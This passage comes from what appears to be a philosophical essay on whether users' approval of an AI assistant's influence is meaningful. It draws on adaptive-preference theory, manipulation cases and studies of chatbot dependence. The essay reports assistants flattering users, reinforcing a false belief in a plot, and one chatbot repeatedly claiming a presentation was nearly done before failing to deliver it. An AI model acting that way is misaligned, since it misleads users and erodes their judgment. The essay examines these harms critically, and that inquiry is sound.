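Some users regret the habit itself. Sharma and colleagues found severe reliance in about one in 2,500 conversations, and some of the users involved kept returning after saying they meant to manage on their own. Those who kept returning are the clearest examples in the data of Frankfurt's unwilling user. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) analyses online posts in which people call themselves "addicted" and describe giving up chatbots after recognising what the habit was doing to their mental health. Others lost confidence in themselves after handing in AI-written work that turned out to contain invented material. These are considered judgments made in hindsight, much as the endorsement test requires. But people who write about quitting are not a representative sample of users, so their posts cannot show how common such regret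 is.

Surveys that return to the same people can do better on that point. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 people a year after they took part in a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024, which had found no increase in dependence. The survey asked about *problematic use*, meaning use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. People who had been more strongly motivated to use AI in 2024, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use. What they used AI for explained this link better than how often they used it, and turning to AI to manage feelings was the main warning sign.

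The result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that how much people use a product does not show whether they want to use it that much. It also makes Tomas's case look a little less safe, because his motive was practical and the same pattern held for practical motives, where the danger lay in a drift towards emotional use. Still, the sample is small, and the study shows a correlation. Problematic use is also a looser idea than unwilling use, since a person could be preoccupied with an assistant, lose sleep over it and be happy about both. Asking whether someone has tried to cut down and failed would best separate the two, but Suh and colleagues left that question out of their scale because it overlapped with another in the survey.

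The users whose opinions matter most are hard to keep in a study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a larger study, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 users answered the second survey, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots. Some of the 108 may have decided that the habit was bad for them, and others may have got bored. The 743 who did not reply could include both the happiest users and the most regretful. The researchers adjusted their estimates for people dropping out, but this cannot show what those people thought. Users with lower well-being might also still endorse their use, knowingly accepting a lonelier life for a companion they value.

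### Users who say they have gained agency

Many regular users would reject the idea that they have lost anything. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and June 2025, the researchers collected diaries from participants, interviewed them, watched them at home and at work, and spoke to them again afterwards. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives.

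The gains ranged from small tasks to large decisions. Liam photographed a broken door, learned what the part was called and fixed it. Koh, whose son is autistic, learned enough to question the clinicians who offered him support. Sarah credited AI with helping her leave an unfaithful boyfriend, and Angela credited it with helping her get a manager fired. The last two cases resemble Maya's and Irene's, but we have no reason to think the boyfriend was faithful or the manager blameless.

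Some users still approved after a serious disappointment. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed to deliver ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot. She thought it had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to more than 80, and had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. She was judging a long relationship, took the failure into account and gave reasons, so her approval is better evidence of reflective endorsement than thumbs-up ratings are.

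Others approved of what they had gained so far but worried about continuing. Travis was relieved to have help with data analysis, but once caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. Valerie enjoyed the free time AI gave her but did not want to become too reliant on AI. Both had second-order preferences about their use that conflicted at least partly with their own convenience. Most participants had concerns but did not plan to change their behavior.

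Beacock and colleagues caution that feeling more capable may not mean being more capable. It is easier to check whether Liam's door is still fixed than whether Rhonda has reached 80 percent of her potential. The researchers often found participants' explanations of how AI had helped them "thin at the level of understanding". One musician thought the AI seemed invested in her growth, and valued its reassurance. People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains and to rely on chatbots in the most sensitive parts of their lives. This may be because they had the most to gain or the fewest other people to ask. The study also recruited only daily users, so it missed anyone who had tried AI, disliked what it did to them and stopped.

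A person's sense of having been in charge can also depend on what they know about the system. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants chatted for a month with Day, an AI companion that followed conversational strategies its designers had programmed. In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed step by step how Day worked, which changed how much credit participants gave themselves and Day for steering the conversations. Rhonda knew that her chatbot could fail her before a meeting, but she may have known much less about why it encouraged her.

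## Preferences adapted to poor options

Some of the daily chatbot users who felt that they had gained agency may have had few people to ask instead. Their approval could still be sound, but people with few options sometimes adjust their wants to what they have, and their approval then partly reflects the lack of alternatives. A preference formed this way is called an *adaptive preference*. It differs from a mistake like Irene's because there may be no false belief to correct.

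### The fox and the grapes

The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who took the idea from a fable. In Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a hungry fox cannot reach some ripe grapes, so he declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster was criticising the utilitarian view that a policy is good to the extent that it satisfies people's wants. On that view, he writes in the title chapter, *Sour grapes* (2016 edition), the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

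In a preface to the same edition, the philosopher Richard Holton separates two of Elster's complaints. The first is that if people adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies. The second is that it seems clear that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he adapts to going without them. Both complaints apply to the endorsement test. A lonely customer might approve of whichever companion app she ended up with, and she might still have been better off with a friend.

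A drive changes the fox's wants "behind his back", as Elster puts it, without the fox ever deciding to stop wanting grapes. Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which a person knows that their options are limited and deliberately shapes their wants to fit. Examples include Stoics and Buddhists who train themselves to want less, and a violinist with arthritis who sets out to become a serious listener. According to Elster, adaptation usually makes the unavailable option look worse and often goes further than circumstances require, while planning usually makes the available options look better. Luc Bovens adds, in *Sour grapes and character planning*, that only planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences, since the fox presumably still likes identical grapes that hang lower.

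### Contentment among deprived people

Elster's fox once wanted the grapes, but the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with people who had never had much reason to hope for what they lacked. One of Sen's examples is a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although widows were generally worse nourished.

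In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes several women in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them, and her husband spent his wages on himself. She protested about neither because she thought that was how things were and would remain. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. She thought the violence was bad but that women had to put up with it. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy.

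A test that required only an absence of regret would pass Jayamma's wages and the village's water. In the case of the water, a supporter of the endorsement test can fairly reply that the women lacked information. Once they had it, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and Nussbaum says they would not choose to go back. Informed reflection gives the right answer here, but asking the women beforehand how satisfied they were would not have revealed it.

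Jayamma's case is harder because she already knew about the pay gap. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma lacked an idea of herself as a person with rights that others were violating. Someone could teach her to see herself that way, but this would be more like persuading her of a view about justice than like showing Irene an old mailing list.

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, suggests a way to keep relying on the person's own judgment. Like Watson, he distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. People whom society has treated badly may lack the courage to desire what others expect as a matter of course. They may value these things as highly as anyone else and desire them less only because they have no hope of getting them and fear disappointment. Sen therefore gives more weight to what a person would value on "serious and fearless reflection".

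Reflective endorsement already requires information and time, and this adds courage, which is harder to supply. An assistant could explain Jayamma's legal position to her in a minute, but it could not honestly give her hope if her employer was never going to change.

### Judging a preference by how it formed

Elster thinks the fox's preference is defective because it is not autonomous, but he never defines autonomy. He treats autonomous desires as those left over after removing the ones that formed in bad ways. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, since we need to know what autonomy is before we can tell which ways are bad. The problem also can't simply be that the fox's wants changed unconsciously, since people become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy.

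Colburn also considers whether higher-order preferences could mark the difference, and rejects the idea using an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife does not want to wash the dishes, but she has a strong higher-order preference to have only obedient desires. Colburn suggests that she may have acquired this ideal because her society offers so little to independent women. The preference she is supposed to use to judge her other desires would then be the adaptive one. Daniel's contempt for people who need help raised a similar difficulty.

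Colburn's own view is that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions:

1. **Endorsement.** If the person reflected on what to pursue in life, she would judge some things to be valuable. She need not actually have reflected.
2. **Independence.** Her reflection is, or would be, free of factors that make it less her own.

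The endorsement condition is close to the hypothetical endorsement that the test uses, so the independence condition is the main addition. Colburn argues that covert influence violates the independence condition. An influence is covert if it explains a person's commitment only while they are unaware that it does. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of an ice cream advertisement during a film. People come out wanting ice cream and think they want it because ice cream is good. If one of them learns about the frames, she will either find her own reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a sincere preference.

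The fox, likewise, cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows he believes it only because he can't reach them. But the violinist can know exactly why she took up listening and still carry on. A practical check would therefore be to tell people the most likely explanation for what they want and see whether they still want it.

Colburn's *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015) goes further and proposes that satisfying a preference improves someone's life only if the preference has no covert explanation. In *Colburn on covert influences* (2011), the philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that Colburn never establishes what is wrong with preferences formed this way. The objection has some merit, since a student might choose chemistry because of a crush he hasn't admitted to himself and be a devoted chemist thirty years later.

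If we judge preferences only by how they formed, we also accept some of the cases that worried Nussbaum. Jayamma could explain that she accepted her situation to save her energy, since nothing was going to change. Nothing about this is covert. Colburn could still object, because he claims only that the absence of covert influence is necessary for independence, not that it is sufficient, but he would have to say what else was wrong. He also describes a woman who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. He counts this as character planning, but admits in a footnote that something may still be wrong with her situation.

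Elster's account can also lead us to reject too many preferences. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. She gave up the ambition because she could not achieve it, much as the fox gave up on the grapes, and she thinks such changes are often for the best.

### Judging a preference by whether it survives reflection

Bruckner argues that philosophers have dismissed many adaptive preferences that are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates these from the bad ones. On his view, an adapted preference that survives reflection is sound, whatever its history, so he would let the opera singer's later self decide. He also resists the view that somebody who sets very low aspirations to avoid frustration has wasted her life. Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) gives history even less importance, arguing that if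 these preferences are a problem, it is not because they are adaptive.

Bruckner's account is the closest to the endorsement test and has the same weakness. He admits that people can reflectively endorse irrational things, and that requiring full information about the alternatives would clearly be too demanding. But if reflecting on familiar facts is enough, the women in Andhra Pradesh would have endorsed their water supply the week before the programme arrived.

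### Judging a preference by whether it conflicts with flourishing

The philosopher Serene Khader starts from what the preference does to the person's life. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she counts a preference as adaptive if

1. it is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
2. the person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing;
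3. we believe the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it critically and experiencing better conditions.

Unlike Elster, Khader does not require an adaptive preference to be irrational or unconscious, or to involve thinking less of what is out of reach. Jayamma can therefore have one while reasoning well. Khader writes mainly about institutions that work with poor women in the global South. She wants these institutions to begin with only a vague and minimal idea of flourishing, then work out with the women what flourishing means in their lives and how to pursue it.

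The third condition resembles hypothetical endorsement, but most versions of that test imagine the person with more information, while Khader also imagines her in better circumstances. Jayamma might need to work for a fair employer for a year, not just read about one, before she wanted fair wages.

But the other two conditions require at least a small theory of flourishing. Nussbaum thinks this is unavoidable. She discusses videos from an organisation of self-employed women in India that encourage poor women to try new kinds of work. In a passage quoted in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), she points out that nobody would call it progress if the videos taught women to hide in the house all day. People approve of how the real videos change preferences because they already think that self-respect and earning a living are good.

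Supporters of the endorsement test therefore face a dilemma. If they judge preferences by how they formed or whether they survive reflection, they can stay neutral about what makes a life good, but they may have to accept Jayamma's wages. If they adopt Khader's definition, they can object to her wages, but only by relying on the kind of theory of the good life they hoped to avoid. Co-operating with the women reduces this problem but does not remove it. Khader admits that some people might deliberate with an institution and still not prefer flourishing, and that these cases are difficult for her theory. The institution would then have to accept their answer or overrule it.

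Nussbaum reduces the risk of paternalism by asking governments to secure *capabilities*, which are real opportunities to do or be something, and to let people decide whether to use them. For example, someone with enough food may still choose to fast. A developer could likewise protect a user's options without trying to change what the user prefers.

### Treating sensible people as dupes

Calling someone's preference adaptive can be insulting, particularly from people who are better off. The philosopher Uma Narayan makes this complaint about discussions of women who veil. She thinks many of these women are bargaining, whereas outsiders tend to see them either as prisoners of patriarchy, who veil only under force, or as its dupes, who fully accept its values. The women's reputation and their elders' approval matter to them practically and emotionally, so a woman may dislike the veil but want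 the good name that comes with it. Narayan says much the same about wearing makeup. The idea of bargaining comes from Kandiyoti's *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, which describes how women pursue their interests within constraints that vary by society and class.

Khader accepts much of this, and lists three mistakes that outsiders make. They assume that people who are making the best of a bad situation prefer it to every alternative, they overlook trade-offs that circumstances force on people, and they mistake unfamiliar ways of living well for deprivation. One of her examples is a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband, because if she refused she might lose his income and her physical safety. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wonders why anyone would call this preference adaptive, since the problem is the woman's options and not what she wants. That seems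 right, so a developer that tried to correct the preferences of people like her would be addressing the wrong problem.

Elizabeth Barnes raises a similar objection on behalf of disabled people. If a physical disability means lacking one of Nussbaum's central capabilities, and Nussbaum discounts the preferences of people who are content without one, then she must discount what many disabled people say about their own lives. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* agrees that it would be unjustified and insulting to exclude them on this basis, but denies that supporters of the capabilities approach have to do so. It also distinguishes two kinds of adaptive preference. A preference is *well-being adaptive* if it is irrational and a poor guide to the person's own interests. It is *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what other people owe the person, whether or not the person reasons well.

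Khader points out that a Bengal widow whose circumstances were unlikely to change might sensibly have adapted to them. She might have given her food to her children because she cared more about their health than her own, or because well-fed children could look after her later. Her contentment could then be entirely rational and still be a poor reason to treat the widowers first.

The distinction also answers part of the objection about dupes, because a developer can respect a user's choice without treating it as proof that nobody owes the user anything better. But it doesn't settle whether the choice is good for that user, which is usually the question an assistant faces.

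### A companion and a lost skill

Agnes, a hypothetical 81-year-old, lives in a village without a bus. She has outlived most of her friends and finds walking difficult. Every evening she talks to an AI companion, and after a year she says she prefers it to visitors, who tire her and forget what she has told them.

Ruth, also invented, used to read long history books. She began asking an assistant for summaries instead, and two years later she can no longer concentrate on a whole book. She doesn't mind, because she has decided that most books are padded articles.

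Agnes already had few options, and the companion fills evenings she would otherwise have spent in silence. Her remark about visitors may be sour grapes, since so few come. One way to find out would be to offer her a weekly lift to a friend's house. If she accepted at once and soon stopped mentioning how tiring people are, she had probably adapted her preference to having little company. If she went for two months and still preferred the companion, Bruckner would accept her preference, and so could Khader, unless more conversation or better conditions might still change it. Any other objection would have to argue that a good life requires human company whether or not Agnes wants it.

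Even if Agnes's preference is adaptive, taking the companion away would leave her with less. She may be right that the companion is the best thing available to her tonight, but the council could not use her contentment to justify the lack of a bus.

The same companion could also narrow her options. Suppose Agnes stops answering the telephone in the evenings and, after a few months, her neighbour gives up calling. Agnes would say the same about visitors as before, but the companion would now be part of the reason so few came. We can't tell from her approval alone whether the companion contributed. A record of who used to call would help, but an app company is unlikely to have one, and keeping one would probably be intrusive.

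The library is still open and Ruth can still afford the books, but using the assistant has gradually left her unable to read them. Her low opinion of long books came after that loss, as in the fable. On Colburn's account, somebody should tell her that she may find books padded because she can no longer finish one. If she has no other grounds for her opinion, she is unlikely to keep it. But she might name five books that really were too long, or say that she would rather spend the time with her children. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and reasons like these are open to discussion.

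Ruth's preference is unlikely to count as adaptive on Khader's definition, because reading long history books is hardly part of basic flourishing and a comfortable home near a library is not a deprived condition. Khader's approach therefore gives grounds for objecting to Jayamma's acceptance but not to Ruth's, while the reverse may be true of Colburn's. Since most people who use an assistant every day are more like Ruth than Jayamma, a minimal theory of flourishing would miss many losses of skill. A fuller theory would catch more of them, but applying it would mean telling Ruth what an educated person should be able to read.

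When the assistant has caused the loss, the developer also has a responsibility that it does not have towards someone who was already isolated. It could warn Ruth early, while she can still finish a book and has no need to despise books. Nobody in this story wanted her to lose interest in reading. A system that deliberately tried to change her preferences would raise a further problem.

It is less clear what anyone should do for Ruth now. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from the perspective of one point in their life and unobjectionable from another. Ruth would once have been horrified to lose her books, but she might now gain little from a year of struggling to read them again, except a renewed sense of what she had lost.

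### Tomas's contentment

Tomas liked the assistant's letters before he lost the ability to write his own, so his liking for them is not sour grapes. But his lack of concern about the loss may be, for example if he tried to write to his sister, failed, and then told himself that his own letters had only ever started quarrels. He never decided to give up editing, so he was not planning his character, and his contentment with the loss is therefore suspect on Elster's account.

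Colburn's account is more favorable to Tomas, provided that he can face the explanation for his preference. Suppose someone tells him that he may have stopped minding only because he can no longer write the letters himself. If he replies that this is probably true but that he would still choose peace with his sister, the influence is not covert. Bruckner presumes that adapted preferences are rational, so Tomas, who has not yet reflected much on the arrangement, passes unless reflection turns him against it.

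Tomas also passes the test under Khader's definition, unless basic flourishing includes being able to speak for oneself to one's own family. Nussbaum's list of capabilities raises a different worry, because it includes practical reason and emotional attachments, and Tomas's lost skill arguably matters to both. Leaving the writing to an assistant would be a free choice if he could also do it himself, but at present he can't. An assistant could respond to this worry without refusing him anything, by sometimes offering to comment on a rough draft. The reason for offering would be that he should have the option of writing for himself, whether or not he misses it now.

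Sen's idea of fearless reflection may fit Tomas's case best. He handed over the messages he found hardest, and he may have been afraid of how his sister would reply. If so, his contentment shows relief, but not how much he values speaking to her in his own words. The assistant could ask whether he would want to write this letter himself if he knew she would not be angry.

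## Endorsement that the AI system has produced

If the assistant asks Tomas whether he would rather write to his sister himself, he answers after months of letting it write for him. His answer may be sincere and still be *AI-shaped endorsement*, which is approval of an AI system's influence that the influence itself helped cause. This differs from Agnes's adaptation to a village without a bus, because an assistant takes part in the conversations in which people form the standards they later judge it by.

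### The circularity objection

The case against relying on such approval has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's later approval supports an influence only if the approval is not simply an effect of that influence.
2. An assistant that changes someone's beliefs or values often changes the standards by which they review it.
3. When it has changed those standards, their approval may be simply an effect of the influence.
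4. So their approval may give the influence no support.

Suppose that Irene takes an afternoon to consider whether the assistant has been good for her. She sensibly begins by checking whether it has been right. It told her that there was a plot, and she believes that there is one, so she concludes that it was right. Her brother told her that she was imagining things, so she concludes that he is naive. Even if she reasons carefully, she is judging the assistant by beliefs that it helped her form.

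The phrase "simply an effect" needs some care, because all approval is an effect of something. A diner who enjoys a meal approves because of the meal, and her approval is still good evidence, since a bad meal would have displeased her. What matters is whether the person would have been less likely to approve if the influence had been bad. In terms of probability:

odds that the influence was good, given approval = odds beforehand × P(approval if good) / P(approval if bad)

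Suppose an AI's influence on a person is equally likely to be good or bad. If 90 percent of people approve of a good influence and 30 percent approve of a bad one, a person's approval raises the odds that the influence was good to 3 to 1. If 90 percent approve either way, the odds stay even, however strongly the person approves. False beliefs seem close to the second case, since the users Sharma and colleagues studied rated conversations above average after adopting them. Approval counts slightly against advice when people approve of bad advice more often than good advice. This can happen, since people in the experiments on sycophantic advice preferred a model that took their side, including in quarrels where outsiders thought they were wrong.

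This calculation assumes that an influence can be good or bad whatever the person thinks of it. That is true for Irene, because either there is a plot or there isn't. It is less clear for Maya, whose standards for a partner have changed. A supporter of the endorsement test might say that approval on reflection *makes* an influence on someone's values acceptable, so it doesn't have to be evidence of anything else. But then any influence strong enough to make the person approve of it would be acceptable, and a developer could pass the test by making its assistant more persuasive.

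### New values overnight

Philosophers have studied this problem with cases much more drastic than an AI assistant's influence. In Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over years. Their dean wants Beth to produce as much as Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly remove Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work. When she reflects critically on her new life, she approves of it as fully as Ann approves of hers.

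Beth wants to work and wants that desire to move her, so she satisfies Frankfurt's account. The philosopher Taylor Cyr describes cases like hers as the basis of a popular objection to accounts that, like Frankfurt's, depend only on the structure of a person's mind when they act. Watson's appeal to values does not obviously help. On the minimal definition that Mele uses in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting* (2013), a person values something if they are motivated towards it and believe it to be good, and Beth now meets both conditions.

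Frankfurt accepted the consequence that a person who identifies with her new character is responsible for what she does because of it, wherever the character came from. He could still condemn the dean while holding Beth responsible for her choices. The consequence is harder for a supporter of the endorsement test to accept, because the test judges influences. If Beth's approval is enough to pass it, the test implies that the dean did nothing wrong.

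Mele thinks the problem is Beth's history. The brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, and the values they gave her are "unsheddable", meaning roughly that she cannot get rid of them or weaken them much for some time. Ann may be just as unable to shed her values, but she acquired them by living with them and thinking about them. The two women could therefore give identical answers to every question about what they want and why, even though only Ann's values are her own. If Mele is right, no questionnaire about Beth's present attitudes could settle whether the dean's influence was acceptable.

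John Christman's account is also historical, but it considers the person's own attitude to that history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and she must be minimally rational and not deceiving herself. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from a trait after reflecting, in a variety of conditions, on how she came to have it.

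The two versions can give different results for Beth. The original Beth would have fought the brainwashers, so her new values fail the earlier version. The new Beth might learn what they did and feel only gratitude. Christman requires her reflection to be free of distorting factors, but she reasons as well as she did before, and it is hard to identify any distortion other than the new values themselves.

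Maya's case is more hopeful. Suppose somebody shows her that the assistant sides with nearly everyone who complains about a partner, and that it would have sided with her partner if he had complained first. If she feels cheated, there is much less reason to call her new standards her own. If she thinks about it for a week and still holds them, they pass the test.

Ronald Dworkin held that a life improves only in ways the person endorses, but in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) he argued that endorsement does not count if the methods used to secure it lessened the person's ability to consider the merits of the change. If the state threatens people with prison until they sincerely adopt an approved religion, their sincerity doesn't show that the threats improved their lives. He was more accepting of making children practise music, because the compulsion is brief and a child who never comes to value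 it has lost little.

This condition deals with Irene better than Christman's does. Once she has learned to treat each innocent explanation as part of the plot, she is less able to assess whether the plot exists, so her endorsement doesn't count. The condition may also apply to Tomas. If he used to find out what he thought by struggling for words, giving up writing has weakened the ability he needs to judge whether he should have given it up.

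*Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) criticises Dworkin for accepting paternalism that people later endorse and then placing arbitrary limits on which endorsements count. It also objects that he concentrates on profound convictions, although people often hold fairly unreflective ones, and that the law inevitably helps to shape what they believe. Unreflective convictions also create a difficulty for judging assistants. Someone who never thought much about privacy, and drifts into telling an assistant everything, has not become worse at reflecting on privacy. The condition would not rule out this change, because there was so little reflection to weaken.

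### Being glad afterwards

People often justify what they do to others by predicting that those others will later approve. Gerald Dworkin described parental paternalism as a wager that children will eventually recognise the wisdom of the restrictions. Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) compares this with an example from Rawls, in which a psychiatrist gives a patient shock therapy that will replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another. The psychiatrist can say that the treatment is permissible because she will be glad of it, but he can explain her gladness only by citing the treatment itself, and that explanation does not justify treating her.

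Howard still thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. Approval is worthless if the treatment simply implants it. But the patient might develop new values over the following years, and be able to defend both the values and the treatment with reasons that don't mention the psychiatrist. It would then be odd to ignore her only because the treatment came first.

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines the same kind of argument in choices people make for themselves. One evening she was deciding between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad the next day, and took this as a good reason to work. But the same reasoning can go badly wrong. Someone might know that an expedition will produce misleading evidence of an important discovery, so that she will come home glad she went, but this gives her no reason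 to go. Irene's case is similar, except that she didn't know at the start that the evidence would be misleading.

Even without misleading evidence, a later preference can be reasonable without justifying the earlier choice. A fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad that he exists. She could later recognise that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish that she had. Yet she should wait. Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something and be no worse placed to judge it, you should prefer it now. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her son, but the girl does not love him yet.

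This case is more troubling for the endorsement test than Irene's because the mother's approval is sincere, informed and reasonable, and she could reflect on it for a year without changing her mind. It still does not show that she made a good choice at fourteen. Harman applies the same reasoning to an imagined choice to join the army reserves. If she joined, she would come to value toughness and respect for authority, but she now likes to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others would call her laziness. She thinks that expecting to be glad she joined is not a good reason to join.

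She also considers a simpler diagnosis, close to the circularity objection, that a person can't justify doing something with a fact that depends on their doing it. She doubts that this captures everything that goes wrong. It also seems to rule out too much, since she would not be glad to have worked on her paper unless she had worked on it. Her own explanation is that gladness usually indicates that a choice was for the best, but certain facts defeat this presumption. The gladness may be unreasonable, or it may rest on misleading evidence, love for someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

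By these criteria, Tomas's gladness that the quarrels have stopped is decent evidence, because they have in fact stopped. Maya's gladness is weaker evidence if she can no longer imagine being the woman who stayed, and feeling it more strongly would not make it better evidence. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would be far more intensely glad of it than she would ever be of having decided against it. Similarly, someone who has grown attached to a companion app may be fervently glad she installed it, though if she had not, she would hardly have noticed being glad about that.

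Howard thinks gladness alone is never a sufficient reason, even in ordinary cases, which is a stricter view than Harman's. If Harman had spent the evening with an old friend instead, she might have been glad of that too. Howard therefore recommends looking at every relevant future. When we judge an assistant, one of these futures is the *baseline*, in which the person's preferences develop without the influence in question.

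Howard's most vivid case is the journalist A. J. Liebling's story of an old clown whose father had broken the boy's legs so that he would walk comically. The old man blessed his father for it. Howard argues that the father should have noticed that a son with broken legs would have few options besides clowning, so his gladness might be mere adaptation. He should also have noticed that a son with sound legs would be glad too, and with good reason. The father can ask whether each son's gladness would be trustworthy, but he should not compare how glad each would be.

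With the same method, an assistant that had told Irene about the mailing list would have left her rightly glad, whereas her present gladness rests on a mistake. But this comparison works only because somebody can check the facts about the mailing list. If Maya had stayed, she might have been just as glad as she is now, and she need not have been mistaken in either case.

### Choices that create their own judge

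The philosopher L. A. Paul's work centres on such choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two ways an experience can transform people. It may teach them what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and it may change their core preferences, goals and way of life. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it, and they say that it is wonderful and that she can't understand until she tries. Their testimony is honest and comes from experience, but becoming vampires may have changed the preferences by which they judge it.

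The vampire example also shows why asking the person beforehand is less helpful than it sounds. Someone who refuses to become a vampire doesn't know what being one would be like. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) argues that such choices change what people care about in ways they can't fully anticipate, which limits their ability to make informed, rational and authentic plans.

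In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) apply the problem to Sunstein's own standard for nudges. They argue that the standard is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because people may be happy with their choice either way. They think that criteria based on welfare might settle these cases, although there are serious questions about whether the two possible lives can be compared on one scale. That may be the best available answer for a lawmaker, but it has a drawback for supporters of the endorsement test, because it would bring back a theory of flourishing in the cases that people's own judgments can't settle.

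Few users change as abruptly as someone who becomes a vampire. Love is a closer comparison because it can change people "little by little", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having a first coffee together doesn't transform anyone. Maya's evenings with the assistant also changed her gradually. She never had to choose between the person she was and the person she became, so there was no obvious moment when anyone could have asked her to choose.

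### Parents, teachers and friends

The strongest reply to the circularity objection is that people constantly shape the standards by which others judge them. A violin pupil judges his teacher with an ear she trained. A woman who learns in therapy to notice when she is placating people may judge the therapist by whether he lets her placate him. Howard points out that everyone's values have some causal history, and that nobody disputes education should influence what children care about. If people could not meaningfully approve of an influence that had helped form their standards, hardly anyone could meaningfully approve of their own upbringing, and a person whom nobody had shaped would have no standards by which to approve of anything.

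The reply defeats any version of the objection that relies on shaping alone to discredit approval. An opponent of AI-shaped endorsement therefore has to find a relevant difference between the violin teacher and the AI assistant.

Giving reasons doesn't reliably distinguish teaching from manipulation, though a natural proposal, following Mele, is that teachers give reasons and manipulators bypass them. Irene's assistant gave her plenty of reasons, but they all supported the same conclusion. Parents teach toddlers to say thank you long before the children can follow an argument for gratitude. The proposal works better for influence through an assistant's manner than through its arguments. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warmer versions of a model became more interested in AI companionship, although nobody had argued them into it.

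**The influencer's interests.** Developers profit when users come back, but therapists also charge by the hour and churches want people to attend. Such an interest doesn't show that approval is unfounded, but it suggests looking first at changes that benefit the influencer, such as Tomas's inability to write without the assistant. Training makes the problem worse in a way that has no close human parallel. Developers adjust assistants towards answers that people prefer, so approval is partly what they have selected the system to produce. A teacher may crave her pupils' approval, but she wasn't selected from thousands of versions of herself for how much they liked her. The more directly a developer trains for approval, the less anyone can learn from users' approval.

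**Concealment.** Hidden influence seems worse than open influence, and the brainwashers certainly hid what they did. But an assistant can shape a belief without hiding anything, and the person may still not notice. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call one form of this *belief offloading*, in which people rely on an AI system to form, keep or revise a belief. They give three conditions:

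1. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the system said or how it framed the matter.
2. They reason from the belief or act on it.
3. They continue to do so afterwards, in other contexts.

In the paper, these are matters of degree, and an interaction can be worrying before it meets all three. Because dependence is a fact about causes, a person can depend on the system for a belief and still feel entirely autonomous, as if they had formed the belief themselves. The paper is conceptual and includes no data on how often this happens.

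One of its examples closely resembles Maya's case. A user asks how to raise a problem with her partner. The assistant helps with the wording, which is ordinary *cognitive offloading*, like keeping passwords on a computer. It also says that he was inconsiderate. She starts an argument and makes later decisions on the assumption that he doesn't respect her, and she comes to believe other things about him that fit that assumption.

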